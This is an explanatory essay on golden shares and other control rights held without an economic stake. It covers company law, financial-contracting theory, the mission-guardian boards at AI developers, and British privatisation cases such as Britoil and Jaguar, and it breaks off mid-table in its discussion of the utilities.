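# Do control rights without an economic stake survive when outside capital grows?

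## What is a control right without an economic stake?

A control right is a legal power over a company's decisions, such as a veto or the power to elect and remove directors. An economic stake is a claim on the company's profits and on the price it would fetch in a sale. Ordinary shares carry both, so most people with control rights also have an economic stake. Some bodies hold control rights that far exceed their stake, or hold them with no stake at all. Governments kept vetoes over companies they sold to private investors, trustees hold similar powers at some publishers, and bodies with a public mission choose directors at OpenAI and Anthropic, two AI developers.

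Company law protects the holder of a control right without an economic stake more than one might expect. If the right is well drafted, it can survive the issue of any number of new shares, even when outside investors put in far more money than the holder ever had. The holder is often more vulnerable to what investors can persuade them to accept.

### How votes come apart from profits

Shareholders usually elect a board of directors, which hires and supervises the executives who run the company. Anthropic, explaining its own unusual structure, says directors are normally attentive to shareholders because shareholders elect them, can remove them and can sue them, and because companies often pay them in stock. A company's founding document sets out which shares carry which powers. In Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, this document is the certificate of incorporation,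 or charter, and in Britain it is the articles of association.

Neither system requires companies to allocate votes and profits in the same proportion. The Delaware Code, in *Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights*, lets a company issue classes of stock with full, limited or no voting powers, along with any special rights set out in its charter. Chief Justice Seitz (2024), in *In re Fox Corporation/Snap Inc. Section 242 Litigation*, describes a class of Fox stock with no general vote. Snap sold shares of this kind to the public, while another class of its stock carries ten votes a share. At Bumble, the dating-app company, a share's votes depend on who owns it. Vice Chancellor Laster of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes, explains that a share carries ten votes if the founder or the investment firm Blackstone owns it, and one vote if anyone else does.

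Dual-class stock gives one class of shares, usually the founders', more votes per share than the class the public buys. The wedge is the gap between a holder's share of control and their share of the economic value. Founders with dual-class stock may have a wide wedge, but they still gain and lose money along with the other shareholders.

In the extreme case, a share can carry control rights and no economic stake. *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (Laster, 2024) concerned an investment bank that had promised its founder, by contract, a say over eighteen categories of board action. The judge noted in passing that the board could put many such powers into a new class of preferred stock, whose terms a company sets separately from those of its common shares. The new class need not change how the equity is divided, because it "could consist of a single golden share",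 and its terms would become part of the charter. The term "golden share" more often means a share, or an equivalent legal rule, that gives a government special powers over a company whatever its economic stake; the official name in Britain is "special share". American lawyers also use "golden share" for private arrangements.

One private arrangement divides voting rights, financial returns and a veto among three groups. *Golden Shares and Social Enterprise* (Thomas, 2022) examines the charters of two companies that use it: Ziel, a clothing manufacturer, and Creative Action Network, which sells artists' designs in support of causes. Founders, staff and other insiders hold the voting stock, which generally pays no dividends, and the company buys it back at its nominal value when they leave. Investors hold preferred stock without ordinary votes. They receive dividends, and the company promises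 to buy back their shares, for example at five times the original price, using 30% of each year's after-tax earnings. An independent foundation holds the golden share, which lets it veto a sale of the company or a change of its mission.

### Vetoes, ceilings and board seats

A veto lets its holder block only certain listed kinds of decisions, and it doesn't let them force the company to act. *Golden shares* (2011), a master's thesis from the Universidade Católica Portuguesa, describes such a veto at two Belgian gas and pipeline companies. The energy minister could oppose transfers of their assets that would harm national energy policy, but had no comparable say over matters such as executive pay.

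A ceiling limits how much of a company other investors can own or how many votes they can cast. The European Commission's *Proportionality Between Ownership and Control in EU Listed Companies* treats these as separate limits. Under a 3% voting ceiling, an investor can buy 20% of a company but cast only 3% of the votes. A 3% ownership ceiling would forbid the purchase. A strict ceiling applies without any decision by its beneficiary, so a government or trustee avoids the awkwardness of refusing a particular bidder. A softer version makes large purchases depend on approval. The Portuguese thesis recounts that investors in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine needed the French economy minister's consent to pass a tenth, a fifth or a third of the capital or votes.

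The power to elect directors is the broadest control right, because the board's authority extends to nearly everything the company does. How much control it gives depends largely on the number of seats. The Belgian government could place two representatives on each of the gas companies' boards, enough to hear what was going on and to ask the minister to annul a decision. A third of Portugal Telecom's directors, including the chairman, needed the Portuguese government's approval. A body that elects a majority can in principle change the management, as can the trust that holds Anthropic's Class T share. Even then its control is indirect, because directors owe their duties to the company and may disagree with the body that chose them.

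### What new shares do to old rights

Suppose a company has 100 ordinary shares, each worth $1 million. One holder owns ten of them. Another owns only one special share, which carries a veto over any sale of the company but no claim on profits. The company then sells 900 new ordinary shares to outside investors at $1 million each.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares | 100 | 1,000 |
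| Votes of the holder with ten shares | 10% | 1% |
| Value of those ten shares | $10 million | $10 million |
| Special share's veto over a sale | Full | Full |
| Value of the ordinary shares under that veto | $100 million | $1 billion |

The ordinary holder has lost nine-tenths of its voting weight but no money, because the new investors paid a fair price. The special share keeps its veto, which now covers ten times as much of other people's property. If blocking a sale cuts the company's value by 5%, investors lose $5 million before the new issue and $50 million after it, while the special share's holder loses nothing in either case.

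Delaware law partly protects the special share in this example. A class of stock gets its own vote on a charter amendment that would harm its particular powers or special rights, but not on one that only weakens its position relative to other shares. Seitz traces the distinction to a 1942 case, *Dickey Clay*, in which a company enlarged a class of stock that ranked ahead of the common stock for dividends. Most of the common stock voted against the plan. The court held that the common stockholders had no separate vote because the plan worsened their relative position without changing the distinctive qualities of their shares. The special shareholder can therefore refuse to give up the veto, but cannot stop the company from issuing the 900 shares unless the charter grants that power.

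Britain's rule is similar. Under the *Companies Act 2006*, a company can vary the rights of a class of shares only as its articles provide or, if they don't cover this, with the consent of three-quarters of that class. If the class has only one share, its owner alone decides whether to give that consent. But the official commentary on the Act notes that the articles may set an easier or harder procedure than the statute's, so their wording matters more than the label "special share".

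The wording of a right to board seats matters too. A right to elect three directors gives control of a five-member board but only a minority on a board of nine. The founder in the Moelis case had guarded against this with an agreement that let him name a majority of the board and barred the company from expanding it beyond eleven seats.

### Legal supports for a mission

Companies that want a mission to last often add other devices, which are easy to overrate. One is the public benefit corporation, which under Delaware law is a for-profit company whose directors must balance investors' returns with a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. According to Thomas, the directors must consider the purpose but need not put it first, and only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares can bring the enforcement suit that the statute provides. The public has no veto,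 and the form has become easier to leave since 2020, when Delaware repealed a rule that required two-thirds of the voting shares to approve conversion into a conventional corporation.

A trust determines who holds the control right but doesn't add to its power, which still comes from the company's charter. Trustees own property under a legal duty to use it as the trust's terms direct, and a purpose trust serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. A veto that a founder holds personally may pass to heirs or lapse at death, whereas trustees can pass it to successors under rules fixed in advance.

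Supermajority clauses make the charter harder to change. Under *DGCL Sec. 242* (Open Casebook), a Delaware amendment normally has to start with the board and then win a majority of the outstanding shares. Whoever elects most of the directors can therefore keep a hostile amendment from reaching a vote, as long as those directors stay loyal to the arrangement. A charter can also require a larger vote, such as two-thirds, but that protects a minority only while it can gather more than a third of the votes. In the example above, the new investors own 90% of the ordinary shares and could pass a two-thirds vote alone. The special share's separate consent would protect its holder much more than the supermajority clause.

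### How a right can weaken without dilution

A sunset is a clause that ends a special right on a set date or when a stated event occurs. Delaware law allows a right to depend on almost any outside event, including somebody's decision. The Moelis founder's ten-vote shares would lose their extra votes if, among other things, he died or his holding fell below 5% of a defined pool of the equity. The 5% condition ties his control to an economic stake. Expiry can matter a great deal. *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism*, a briefing from the European Corporate Governance Institute, reports that after 15% voting caps lapsed in Britain's privatised utilities, buyers took over all but one of the twelve regional electricity companies within two years.

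Courts can limit control rights. European judges have struck down many government golden shares. In Britain, the class-consent rule does not affect the courts' powers over company reconstructions and unfair treatment of members. The law-firm note *Mission Protection for Traditional Companies* reports that American courts have refused to enforce vetoes over bankruptcy filings when the holder was a creditor, but have sometimes respected them when the holder was a true equity holder. It is uncertain how courts would treat a veto held by the owner of a single share with trivial economic value.

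Bypassing a control right means leaving it in place but achieving the result it forbids by other means. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes how the consumer-goods company Unilever did this to its own subsidiary. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that independent directors would control the subsidiary's board and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors decided not to renew the licence of Ben & Jerry's Israeli partner. In 2022 Unilever gave the partner everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently.

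Changing a company's state of incorporation can have the same effect. Vice Chancellor Fioravanti, also of the Court of Chancery, describes a company whose charter required two-thirds of the votes for an amendment. Its board proposed converting it into a Nevada corporation, which by statute required only a simple majority, and the chief executive already controlled about 49% of the votes. A drafter who wants a veto to hold has to account for conversions, mergers and asset transfers as well as amendments.

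Class consent does not protect a control right if its holder agrees to weaken it. A company short of cash may find an investor who will invest only if the holder accepts narrower powers. If the alternative is insolvency or a weaker company, agreeing may look like the responsible choice. Investors can exert this pressure without an explicit threat. Thomas quotes Ziel's founder as saying that many investors were reluctant to accept a deal without voting rights. A waiver is even less visible, because the holder decides not to use a right, or releases somebody from it, without changing the charter.

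Investors can also obtain offsetting rights. The charters that Thomas studied give investors vetoes over sales, public offerings and charter changes, alongside the foundation's golden share. The investors and the foundation can then block each other. Anthropic gave its later investors a board seat when it created the trust's stock, and it lets a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter call this last provision a kill switch.

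The people who hold a control right can also be influenced. Fried and Reiter use the term "mission guardians" for self-appointed overseers who can override investors for the sake of a company's mission. They report the usual criticism that such guardians will give way because the company must raise funds, keep its business partners and placate its founders and equity-paid staff. Capital pressure here means any such push, whether it comes from investors, bidders, lenders or employees. Fried and Reiter accept this danger but add the opposite one, that guardians who answer to nobody may do too much and harm both investors and the mission.

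### Three meanings of survival

A control right can be said to survive if it still exists, if its terms are intact, or if its holder can use it against investors' wishes. Expiry ends the right. A negotiated exception or a new kill switch changes its terms but does not end it. Bypassing the right or influencing its holder may deprive it of practical force without changing its terms. The law firm Keystone Law writes in *Do golden shares really protect control?* (2026) that the power of a golden share may be "more symbolic than real".

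If the documents are public, anyone can check whether a control right exists and what its terms are. It is much harder to observe whether the holder can use it. An unused veto may mean that investors never proposed anything objectionable, that they dropped plans they expected the holder to block, or that the holder did not dare to object. According to Fried and Reiter, Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever settled their conflicts behind closed doors for about two decades, so an outsider in 2015 could hardly have told which of these was happening. The informative cases are those in which the holder and the investors plainly wanted different things.

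## Why would investors push against a holder who has no money at stake?

Investors and the holder of a control right can want different things even when both act in good faith. An investor who buys a share expects a return. A trustee or a minister with a veto may care about safety, a newspaper's independence or the national energy supply, and gains nothing if the company doubles in value. No contract can settle every future question, so the two sides cannot resolve all their disagreements before the investor puts money in.

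### Who decides what the contract leaves open

*Financial Contracting* (Hart, 2001) gives the example of a computer manufacturer and a software producer signing a contract in 1980. They could not have written a clause for the rise of the internet. Economists call such a contract incomplete. The parties cannot list the right response to every surprise, but they can agree on who will choose the response by assigning control rights, such as the right to replace the chief executive or close the business.

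Aghion and Bolton (1992), in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, asked how an entrepreneur with no money and a wealthy investor should divide control. The investor cares only about cash, while the entrepreneur also cares about private benefits, which are things of value that investors do not share. Hart's examples include satisfaction in the work and the chance to give jobs to relatives. A trustee's satisfaction in seeing a mission fulfilled also fits the definition, though the public may benefit from the mission too.

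Hart illustrates the conflict with a project that is losing money. Closing it now would save $200 but take away a private benefit worth $100 to the entrepreneur, so the two parties together would be better off closing it. An entrepreneur who owns 10% of the cash flow would keep it going, because their share of the saving is only $20. If closing would save just $80, the parties together would do better to continue, but an investor with control would close the project anyway. Since neither side always makes the better decision, Aghion and Bolton would give each side control in the situations where its preferences do the least damage, provided the investor still expects to get their money back.

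This last condition shifts control towards investors. Suppose a company faces two equally likely futures. In both, the decision investors prefer would produce $100 million in cash, and the decision a mission's trustees prefer would produce $40 million. Investors receive all the cash, and nobody renegotiates.

| Who decides | Expected cash, and so the most that investors would put in |
|---|---|
| Trustees in both futures | $40 million |
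| Trustees in one, investors in the other | $70 million |
| Investors in both futures | $100 million |

If the company needs $30 million, the trustees can keep control in both futures. If it needs $60 million, they have to give up control in one of them, ideally the one where doing so would harm the mission less. If it needs $90 million, investors will invest only if they have control in both. Aghion and Bolton's model has the same three stages. However, Vauhkonen (2002) showed in *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting* that their main result about conditional control holds only under an additional condition.

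Whether trustees keep control depends on how much the company needs compared with what it can credibly pay back while they are in charge, not on the size of the investment alone. If every figure in the example were ten times larger, a company that needed $300 million could still leave its trustees in charge, because their decisions would produce $400 million. But a company that will spend heavily for years before it earns a profit is in a weak position to protect them.

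Investors might also pay the holder to agree to what they want. In Hart's first case, the entrepreneur would agree to close the project for anything above $80, and the investor would pay up to $180. Unlike a founder, a trustee cannot lawfully keep such a payment, although a foundation might accept money for its charitable work. Investors who cannot buy consent have to pressure the holder, or try to replace the holder or change the rules.

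### What venture investors ask for

Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) compared this theory with real contracts. Fourteen venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, gave them the documents for 213 investments in 119 companies between 1986 and 1999. The venture investors in a company together held about half of the claims on its cash flow, founders held about 30%, and employees and others held the rest. Investors had a majority of the votes in 53% of funding rounds if management met all its targets, and in 69% if it missed them. Investors controlled a majority of board seats in 25% of rounds, founders did in 14%, and neither side did in 61%.

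Many of the contracts moved control when particular events occurred. One gave investors voting control if earnings fell below an agreed amount, and another gave them a majority of the board if the company failed to recruit a chief executive within nine months. Control could also move away from investors. In 95% of rounds, their special shares would automatically become ordinary ones if the company went public on good enough terms. The required share price was typically three times what the investors had paid.

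Investors gained control as they put in more money. They had a board majority in 12% of first rounds, compared with 25% of all rounds. Kaplan and Stromberg explain that founders gave up control and cash-flow rights in exchange for more funding, which is consistent with Aghion and Bolton's theory. Causation is harder to show, because investors may also put in more money when they expect more control. The sample was also not random. It came from venture firms the researchers already knew and covered 59% of the funding rounds completed by the companies in it.

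Each group's share of the votes was also fairly close to its share of the cash flow. On average, the investors' share of the votes was 1.16 times their share of the cash flow, and the founders' was 1.08 times theirs. Both groups had a large economic stake in the decisions they controlled, so the contracts show what investors usually want from founders but are only indirect evidence of how investors would treat a trustee who owns nothing.

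Bargaining power has shifted toward founders since the 1990s, at least at the most popular companies. Goodwin's *When Everyone Wants In* (2026), a law firm's account of AI financings, reports that founders often scale back investors' vetoes. For example, investors may be able to block a sale of the company only if it would return less than a set multiple of their investment. This fits the theory, because a company can raise a great deal of money without giving up much control when investors are competing to get in.

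### How a small stake magnifies the conflict

A second body of theory concerns how controllers use their control. *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity* (Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis, 2000) examines people who control a company while owning a small part of it. Its main examples are families that used dual-class stock or chains of holding companies, but the algebra applies to any controller.

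Suppose a company must choose between project X and project Y. Each has a total value V. Part of this, B, is a private benefit that only the controller enjoys. The rest, V − B, is cash for all the shareholders. A controller who owns a fraction a of the cash flow receives

a(V − B) + B, which equals aV + (1 − a)B.

Now suppose that Y is more valuable in total but X gives the controller a larger private benefit. The controller will choose X if

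aV(X) + (1 − a)B(X) > aV(Y) + (1 − a)B(Y).

Rearranging this gives

V(Y) − V(X) < ((1 − a)/a) × (B(X) − B(Y)).

The left side is the value lost by choosing the worse project. The right side is the controller's extra private benefit times a number that depends only on their stake.

| Controller's share of the cash flow (a) | Multiplier, (1 − a)/a | Loss in value that a controller would tolerate for $1 million of extra private benefit |
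|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | Up to $1 million |
| 10% | 9 | Up to $9 million |
| 1% | 99 | Up to $99 million |
| 0.1% | 999 | Up to $999 million |

As the controller's stake falls, the multiplier rises slowly at first and then very fast. It increases by about 0.04 when the stake falls from 50% to 49%, but jumps from 49 to 99 when the stake falls from 2% to 1%. It grows without limit as the stake approaches zero. At exactly zero the fraction is undefined, but the earlier inequality still applies. The terms containing V disappear, so the controller picks the project with the larger private benefit, whatever it costs the shareholders.

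Bebchuk and colleagues assume that a controller gets a small private benefit from choosing the worse of two projects, equal to 3% of that project's value. A controller who owns half the company will then reject the better project if it is less than 3% more valuable. For a controller who owns a tenth, the threshold rises to 27%. By the same arithmetic, a controller with a 1% stake would reject the better project unless it was worth nearly four times as much as the worse one.

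The result also applies to selling part of the business. If an asset gives the controller a private benefit worth 5% of its value, one who owns half the company will sell it for 5% above that value, while one who owns a tenth will demand 45% above it. A controller with no stake, who values keeping the asset for its own sake, would not sell at any price.

New outside money therefore affects founders and mission holders differently. A founder whose stake falls from 10% to 1% over several funding rounds becomes a much greater risk to the other shareholders, because the multiplier rises from 9 to 99. New money doesn't change the stake of a special shareholder with no claim on profits, because that stake was zero from the start.

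Investors see a controller with no stake as an unlimited risk, while defenders of a mission can see the lack of a stake as the purpose of the arrangement. If a trustee owned 1% of a company worth $1 trillion, a project that damaged the mission but raised the company's value by 10% would make that trustee $1 billion richer, whereas a trustee with no stake would gain nothing by approving it.

The model also counts only value within the company. If project Y is more profitable because it harms outsiders, choosing X could be better for society even though investors lose money. Investors face a difficulty here because the inequality has the same form whether the holder acts on principle or on a whim.

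Bebchuk and colleagues point out that reputation and the law can both restrain a controller, which the formula leaves out. A controller who treats investors badly will have to sell the next batch of shares at a lower price, and minority shareholders have some legal protection. Reputation should matter to a mission holder too if the company needs to keep raising money. The scope of the right also matters, since a veto over sales exposes investors to less risk than the power to choose the board does.

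### What growth adds

A veto that costs investors 1% of a company's value costs them $1 million if the company is worth $100 million, and $10 billion if it is worth $1 trillion. The legal cost of removing the veto may grow much more slowly, because in either case lawyers have to draft an amendment, get it approved and perhaps defend it in court.

Suppose pushing against the holder costs investors $50 million. They would save only $1 million at the smaller company, but $10 billion at the larger one. The savings exceed the cost once the company is worth more than $5 billion.

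Growth also makes it easier for one investor to act alone. Hart explains that small shareholders seldom try to improve a company's management because they would bear the cost themselves and share the benefit with everyone else. An investor with a 5% stake would gain only $50,000 from removing the veto at the $100 million company, but $500 million at the trillion-dollar company, enough to pay the whole $50 million bill.

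Investors who knew about the veto may have paid less for their shares because of it. That discount compensates them for the veto's expected cost, but they would still gain a $10 billion windfall if the veto disappeared, so they still have an incentive to remove it.

Removing the holder may also become harder as the company's value rises. If the law requires the holder's consent, the holder can demand a large payment or refuse. Politicians and regulators also tend to watch a trillion-dollar company more closely than a small one. The calculation therefore shows that investors have a growing motive to act, but not that they will succeed.

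### The case that overseers will give way

Investors who cannot remove a right can still try to influence the person who holds it. They cannot reward a trustee with a higher share price, but they can threaten the company through which the trustee pursues the mission. Trustees might value a strict safety policy at 100, a relaxed policy at 60 and the company's failure at zero. If insisting on the strict policy leaves the company with less than a 60% chance of raising its next round, they should accept the relaxed one, and they can do so in good faith.

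Weiss (2026) argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that this is a general weakness of AI companies that give control to financially disinterested outsiders. Board seats and vetoes are not the only sources of power, since investors, technology companies and founders may control money, computing power or knowledge that the startup cannot do without. Weiss argues that even overseers whose interests match society's might give in if the startup would otherwise fail.

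Venture investors often get regular chances to apply this pressure because they provide money in stages. Fried and Reiter note that a 2025 draft of Weiss's paper made this point about safety. In Kaplan and Stromberg's sample, almost 15% of funding rounds held back some of the promised money until the company met certain conditions. Most of the other companies would need another round before they could go public. Investors can apply pressure by refusing to take part in that round, even if they have no vote or veto.

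Soon after OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive in 2023 and then took him back, the law professor Roberto Tallarita made a related argument in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023). He wrote that because AI companies need so much cash, "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive". Hinks (2023), in *Avoiding AI catastrophe is ‘beyond corporate governance’*, reports Tallarita's conclusion that governments will have to deal with the risk of catastrophe.

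*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, puts less emphasis on investors. It takes its title from a theory that the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales published in 2017 about public companies with social commitments. In their theory, a bidder offers a high price for a responsible company, planning to make it more profitable by abandoning those commitments. Each small shareholder knows their shares won't decide the outcome, so they feel little responsibility and sell. Directors who want to keep control anticipate such a bid and abandon the commitments themselves. Hart and Zingales suggested several ways to prevent this, including an entrenched board like that of a charitable foundation.

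According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, taking power away from shareholders does not address the influence of "superstakeholders", the chapter's term for employees, suppliers and others with a large stake in the company's future profits. AI companies depend heavily on scarce researchers and on the resources of large technology firms. At OpenAI in 2023, employees and Microsoft got the chief executive reinstated although neither had a formal right to overrule the directors.

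The pressure will vary by company. Goodwin's account of recent deals suggests that a company with many willing investors can do without any one of them. It may find its leading researchers much harder to replace. Staff paid in equity could therefore still exert strong pressure even when money is plentiful.

The argument is also hard to disprove. When overseers approve a profitable product, a critic may interpret what the overseers consider a reasonable judgement about risk as surrender. Outsiders could distinguish the two more easily if overseers published in advance what they would refuse to allow. Weiss suggests that these structures may be better understood as a way to advertise a commitment to safety than to enforce it, but accepts that other designs might work better.

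### The case that overseers will go too far

Fried and Reiter call these overseers mission guardians and think they may also do too much. A company can link an executive's pay to profits, but nobody has found an equivalent formula for benefiting humanity. If investors can't dismiss the guardians either, the guardians answer only to themselves. They might impose a large cost on investors and achieve very little. They might even harm investors and defeat their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble."

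The formula from Bebchuk and colleagues explains why guardians with no stake might not protect investors from losses, since they have no financial reason to. It doesn't explain why guardians would damage a mission they care about. Explaining that requires something like Weiss's point about competence. Outside overseers usually know less about the product than the founders do, and being free of conflicts of interest doesn't make up for that.

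Fried and Reiter identify only three companies whose guardians could override investors to pursue a mission sharply at odds with investors' interests: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors could not dismiss the guardians at the first two, and Fried and Reiter think both cases ended in double trouble. Ben & Jerry's ice cream stayed on sale in Israel against its directors' wishes. At OpenAI, the failed dismissal of the chief executive led most of the directors to leave, and several safety-minded researchers left later.

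Two failures out of two is little evidence. If only half of all such arrangements failed, a random pair would both fail a quarter of the time. The arrangement at Ben & Jerry's also lasted about two decades before it broke down. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that guardians might work well elsewhere, perhaps indefinitely. Fried also discloses having given expert evidence in a private arbitration related to one of these conflicts.

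Fried and Reiter exclude Hershey and Novo Nordisk, which have both outside investors and a controlling mission body, because the missions there fit well with investors' interests. They also exclude Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, which have no outside investors. These exclusions make sense for a study of severe conflict, but they mean that we can't infer much from the two failures about mission-controlled companies in general, most of which may never face such a dispute.

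The same two cases have another interpretation. At both companies, the guardians used their legal powers, and a party with more practical power then reversed or bypassed their decision. Much of the harm to the mission followed from that defeat. The guardians may have chosen badly, as Fried and Reiter believe. They may also have made a defensible choice but lacked the money, staff or business relationships to enforce it, which is close to what Weiss and the *Harvard Law Review* chapter would predict. The two critiques disagree about whether guardians will confront investors, but their views on who is likely to win are closer than they first appear.

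The disagreement affects how a company designs the right. A kill switch, such as the one at Anthropic, lets investors remove guardians who go too far. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that it also makes guardians more likely to do too little, but they expect companies that appoint guardians in future to include one.

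## What happened to golden shares in Britain's privatised utilities and industrial companies?

Margaret Thatcher's governments sold many state-owned businesses in the 1980s and kept special shares in some of them. Most of the special shares in utilities and industrial companies had gone by 2004, even though a government should be better able than a trustee to keep them, since it doesn't depend on the company for income and investors cannot dismiss it. Some of the shares expired on dates fixed in advance, and ministers gave up others when a buyer appeared or when they no longer saw a need for them.

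### How a special share worked

A Treasury minister described the standard design in Hansard (1996), the official record of Parliament. The government held one special share, usually with a face value of £1. The company's articles barred any person, or group acting together, from holding more than 15% of the shares, and the board could remove the votes from any shares above that limit. Changing the limit, or the clause that protected it, required both a resolution of the ordinary shareholders and the government's written consent. The special share gave the government no votes at general meetings and no say in daily business. The government could redeem the share at any time by returning it to the company for its face value.

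The 15% limit made the share easy to defend. A bidder needs more than half the votes to control a company, so the government could stop a takeover by refusing to consent to a change in the articles.

Politics explains much of the design of golden shares. In HM Treasury's *BP Sale* (1987), a file of internal papers, the Economic Secretary, a junior Treasury minister, gave a political reason for inventing them. Privatisation already had to overcome popular prejudice against free enterprise and competition, and the minister thought it would have been foolish to confront fears of foreign ownership and takeovers at the same time. Ministers also distinguished between companies they wanted to keep British permanently, for defence or strategic reasons, and newly privatised companies that needed temporary protection.

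Although temporary protection implies an end date, few of the early golden shares had one. A parliamentary answer from December 1987, also headed *Golden shares*, lists twelve companies in which the government held them. According to Hansard (1988), the shares were normally redeemable at the government's request, but Enterprise Oil's was due to end in 1988 and Jaguar's in 1990.

Golden shares with no expiry date could outlast their purpose. The Treasury file shows that ministers agreed Amersham International, a maker of radioactive products, should lose its protection sooner rather than later, but put off the decision because it would be politically awkward. Lord Young, the Trade and Industry Secretary, warned that such shares might "quite illogically" acquire a protected status.

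### Britoil

Britoil, a North Sea oil company based in Glasgow, had a special share with no end date and unusually strong powers. Nigel Lawson, then Energy Secretary, told Parliament in 1982 that the share would be a formidable deterrent to any unacceptable buyer and that he had no intention of redeeming it. Under Article 71 of the company's articles, if somebody tried to take control of the board, the share gave the government enough extra votes to outvote all other shareholders on the choice of directors. If somebody bid for or controlled more than half the votes, the government could outvote all other shareholders on everything.

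But Article 71 did not stop anyone from buying shares. On 8 December 1987 the oil company BP bought 14.7% of Britoil and announced that it wanted about twice as much. Britoil's board preferred an American company, Arco, which was offering 350p a share, significantly more than BP. Ten days later the Treasury announced that, in present circumstances, it would use the special share to stop any bidder from gaining control of the board. According to Hansard (1988), Lawson, by now Chancellor of the Exchequer, repeated this in January, and a member of Parliament put the offer under discussion at about 450p. BP was not deterred, and by 23 February it owned some 80% of the ordinary shares.

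In December, a Treasury official, D. J. L. Moore, had already doubted that the government could keep outvoting a majority owner for long. He thought that either the bidder would have to retreat or the government would have to redeem its golden share. Unlike a 15% limit, which prevents a majority owner from emerging, Britoil's golden share let one emerge and then required ministers to overrule it at every important vote. That would have drawn them into running an oil company they had just privatised.

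BP and the government negotiated instead, and Lawson announced the terms in Hansard (1988). BP planned to spend £300 million to £325 million a year on North Sea exploration by 1990, compared with about £200 million for BP and Britoil in 1988. It would run its British, Norwegian and Irish exploration and production business from Glasgow and would not cut the total number of jobs in Glasgow and Aberdeen as a result of the takeover. The government would help choose Britoil's chairman and most of its non-executive directors. In return, it would not use the special share while BP kept its promises. Lawson said that if BP broke them, the government could still remove the entire board.

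BP obtained this waiver by promising jobs and investment rather than paying for it. It could not buy the special share itself because, as Hansard (1990) records, only a minister or the Treasury's solicitor could hold it. The Treasury's legal adviser had warned against demanding that a bidder move its headquarters to Scotland, because it might breach European law and give Britoil's shareholders grounds to sue. Moore suggested instead letting bidders show what they would do for Scotland and judging each bid on its merits.

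Opposition politicians thought the government had got too little in return. Labour's John Smith said that the share was supposed to guarantee Britoil's independence, and that the government had now given that independence away. Alex Salmond, a Scottish nationalist, pointed out that BP's planned spending was less than the two companies had spent separately in 1985. Lawson answered that oil prices had collapsed in 1986, so it was fairer to compare the plan with current spending.

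The government redeemed the share in July 1990. In Hansard (1990), the energy minister Peter Morrison reports that estimated reserves in Britoil's producing fields had risen by 24.5%, against a promised 5%, and that BP had added about 500 jobs in Scotland overall. BP also expected to meet its exploration target with 87 wells that year, though it would operate only 39 of them. Labour's Frank Dobson objected that BP was counting wells on land it had sold. He added that a parliamentary committee had advised keeping the share for the time being and doubted that BP had honoured the spirit of its employment promises. The promises lasted only until 1990, and Morrison accepted that BP would then be as free as any other oil company. The special share had therefore kept Britoil independent for about five years and bound its new owner to conditions for a little over two.

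### Jaguar

The special share in the carmaker Jaguar had the standard 15% limit. According to Hansard (1986), it was meant to protect the company from unwelcome bids in its formative years after privatisation in August 1984, and it would lapse on 31 December 1990.

Ford and General Motors were already building stakes in Jaguar when the government acted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain to Drop Rule That Bars Sale of Jaguar*. On 31 October 1989 Nicholas Ridley, the new Trade and Industry Secretary, told Parliament that he would agree to remove the limit if 75% of Jaguar's shareholders voted for it. The announcement surprised the company, Prokesch (1989) reported in *Britain Eases Curb On Jaguar*. Ford soon offered $2.38 billion, or $13.32 a share. This was nearly twice Jaguar's earlier market value, according to *Ford to Buy Jaguar for $2.38 Billion* (1989), and General Motors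 declined to compete.

Ridley could have blocked any holding above 15% for another fourteen months, but he gave up that power without asking for anything in return. Labour's Bryan Gould asked why he had not used it to win promises from the bidders. Ridley replied, in Hansard (1989), that the board should judge what was best for the company and that the share would soon expire anyway. He also said that the share had never given ministers control over factories or research.

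His last point is weak, because Britoil's share gave ministers no control over exploration budgets or jobs either, yet Lawson won promises about both by threatening to use the powers it did have. The approaching end date was a better reason. If Ridley had asked too much, Ford could have waited until 1991 and promised nothing. A veto that expires on a fixed date loses bargaining power as that date approaches, even though its legal force stays the same until then.

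Jaguar's need for capital also mattered. Ridley cited a widespread view that its finances and technology needed strengthening, and agreed with a colleague that it had to invest heavily to keep up with its competitors. Trustees are in a similar position when they accept investors' terms because the company might otherwise suffer. But Ridley also told Parliament that December that he did not particularly like special shares, because they could force a minister into a choice that looked partial (Hansard, 1989), so he might have let Ford in even if Jaguar had not needed the money.

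### The water and electricity companies

The government sold ten water and sewerage companies in England and Wales in December 1989, and twelve regional electricity companies a year later. It kept a special share in each, backed by the 15% limit and with an end date fixed in advance. The special shares in the water companies ended on 1 January 1995, except for Welsh Water's, which lost its powers in April 1996 after a shareholder vote. Those in the electricity companies ended on 31 March 1995.

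These expiries come close to a natural experiment, because a rule changed for a whole industry on a known date. Oxera's *Special rights of public authorities in privatised EU companies* (2005) used them to measure what the limits had prevented. Oxera, a consultancy, wrote it for the European Commission, which was challenging special shares in court at the time. The Commission therefore had an interest in the findings, but the takeover dates are easy to check.

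The American utility Southern Company announced the first successful bid for an electricity company in July 1995. Buyers had completed four takeovers by early November. The eleventh takeover, of Yorkshire Electricity, closed on 1 April 1997, one day after the two-year mark usually given in summaries of the study. Seven of the eleven buyers were American. The twelfth company, Southern Electric, stayed independent until its 1998 merger with a Scottish utility only because the government had blocked an earlier bid on competition grounds.

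Oxera also studied share prices. It removed the movement of the British stock market from each company's daily return. The remainder, called an abnormal return, is an estimate of how investors reacted to news about the company or its industry.

| Date | Event | Abnormal return that day |
|---|---|---|
| 14 December 1994 | The conglomerate Trafalgar House says it may bid for Northern Electric | Northern 10%; the other eleven electricity companies 6.6% on average |
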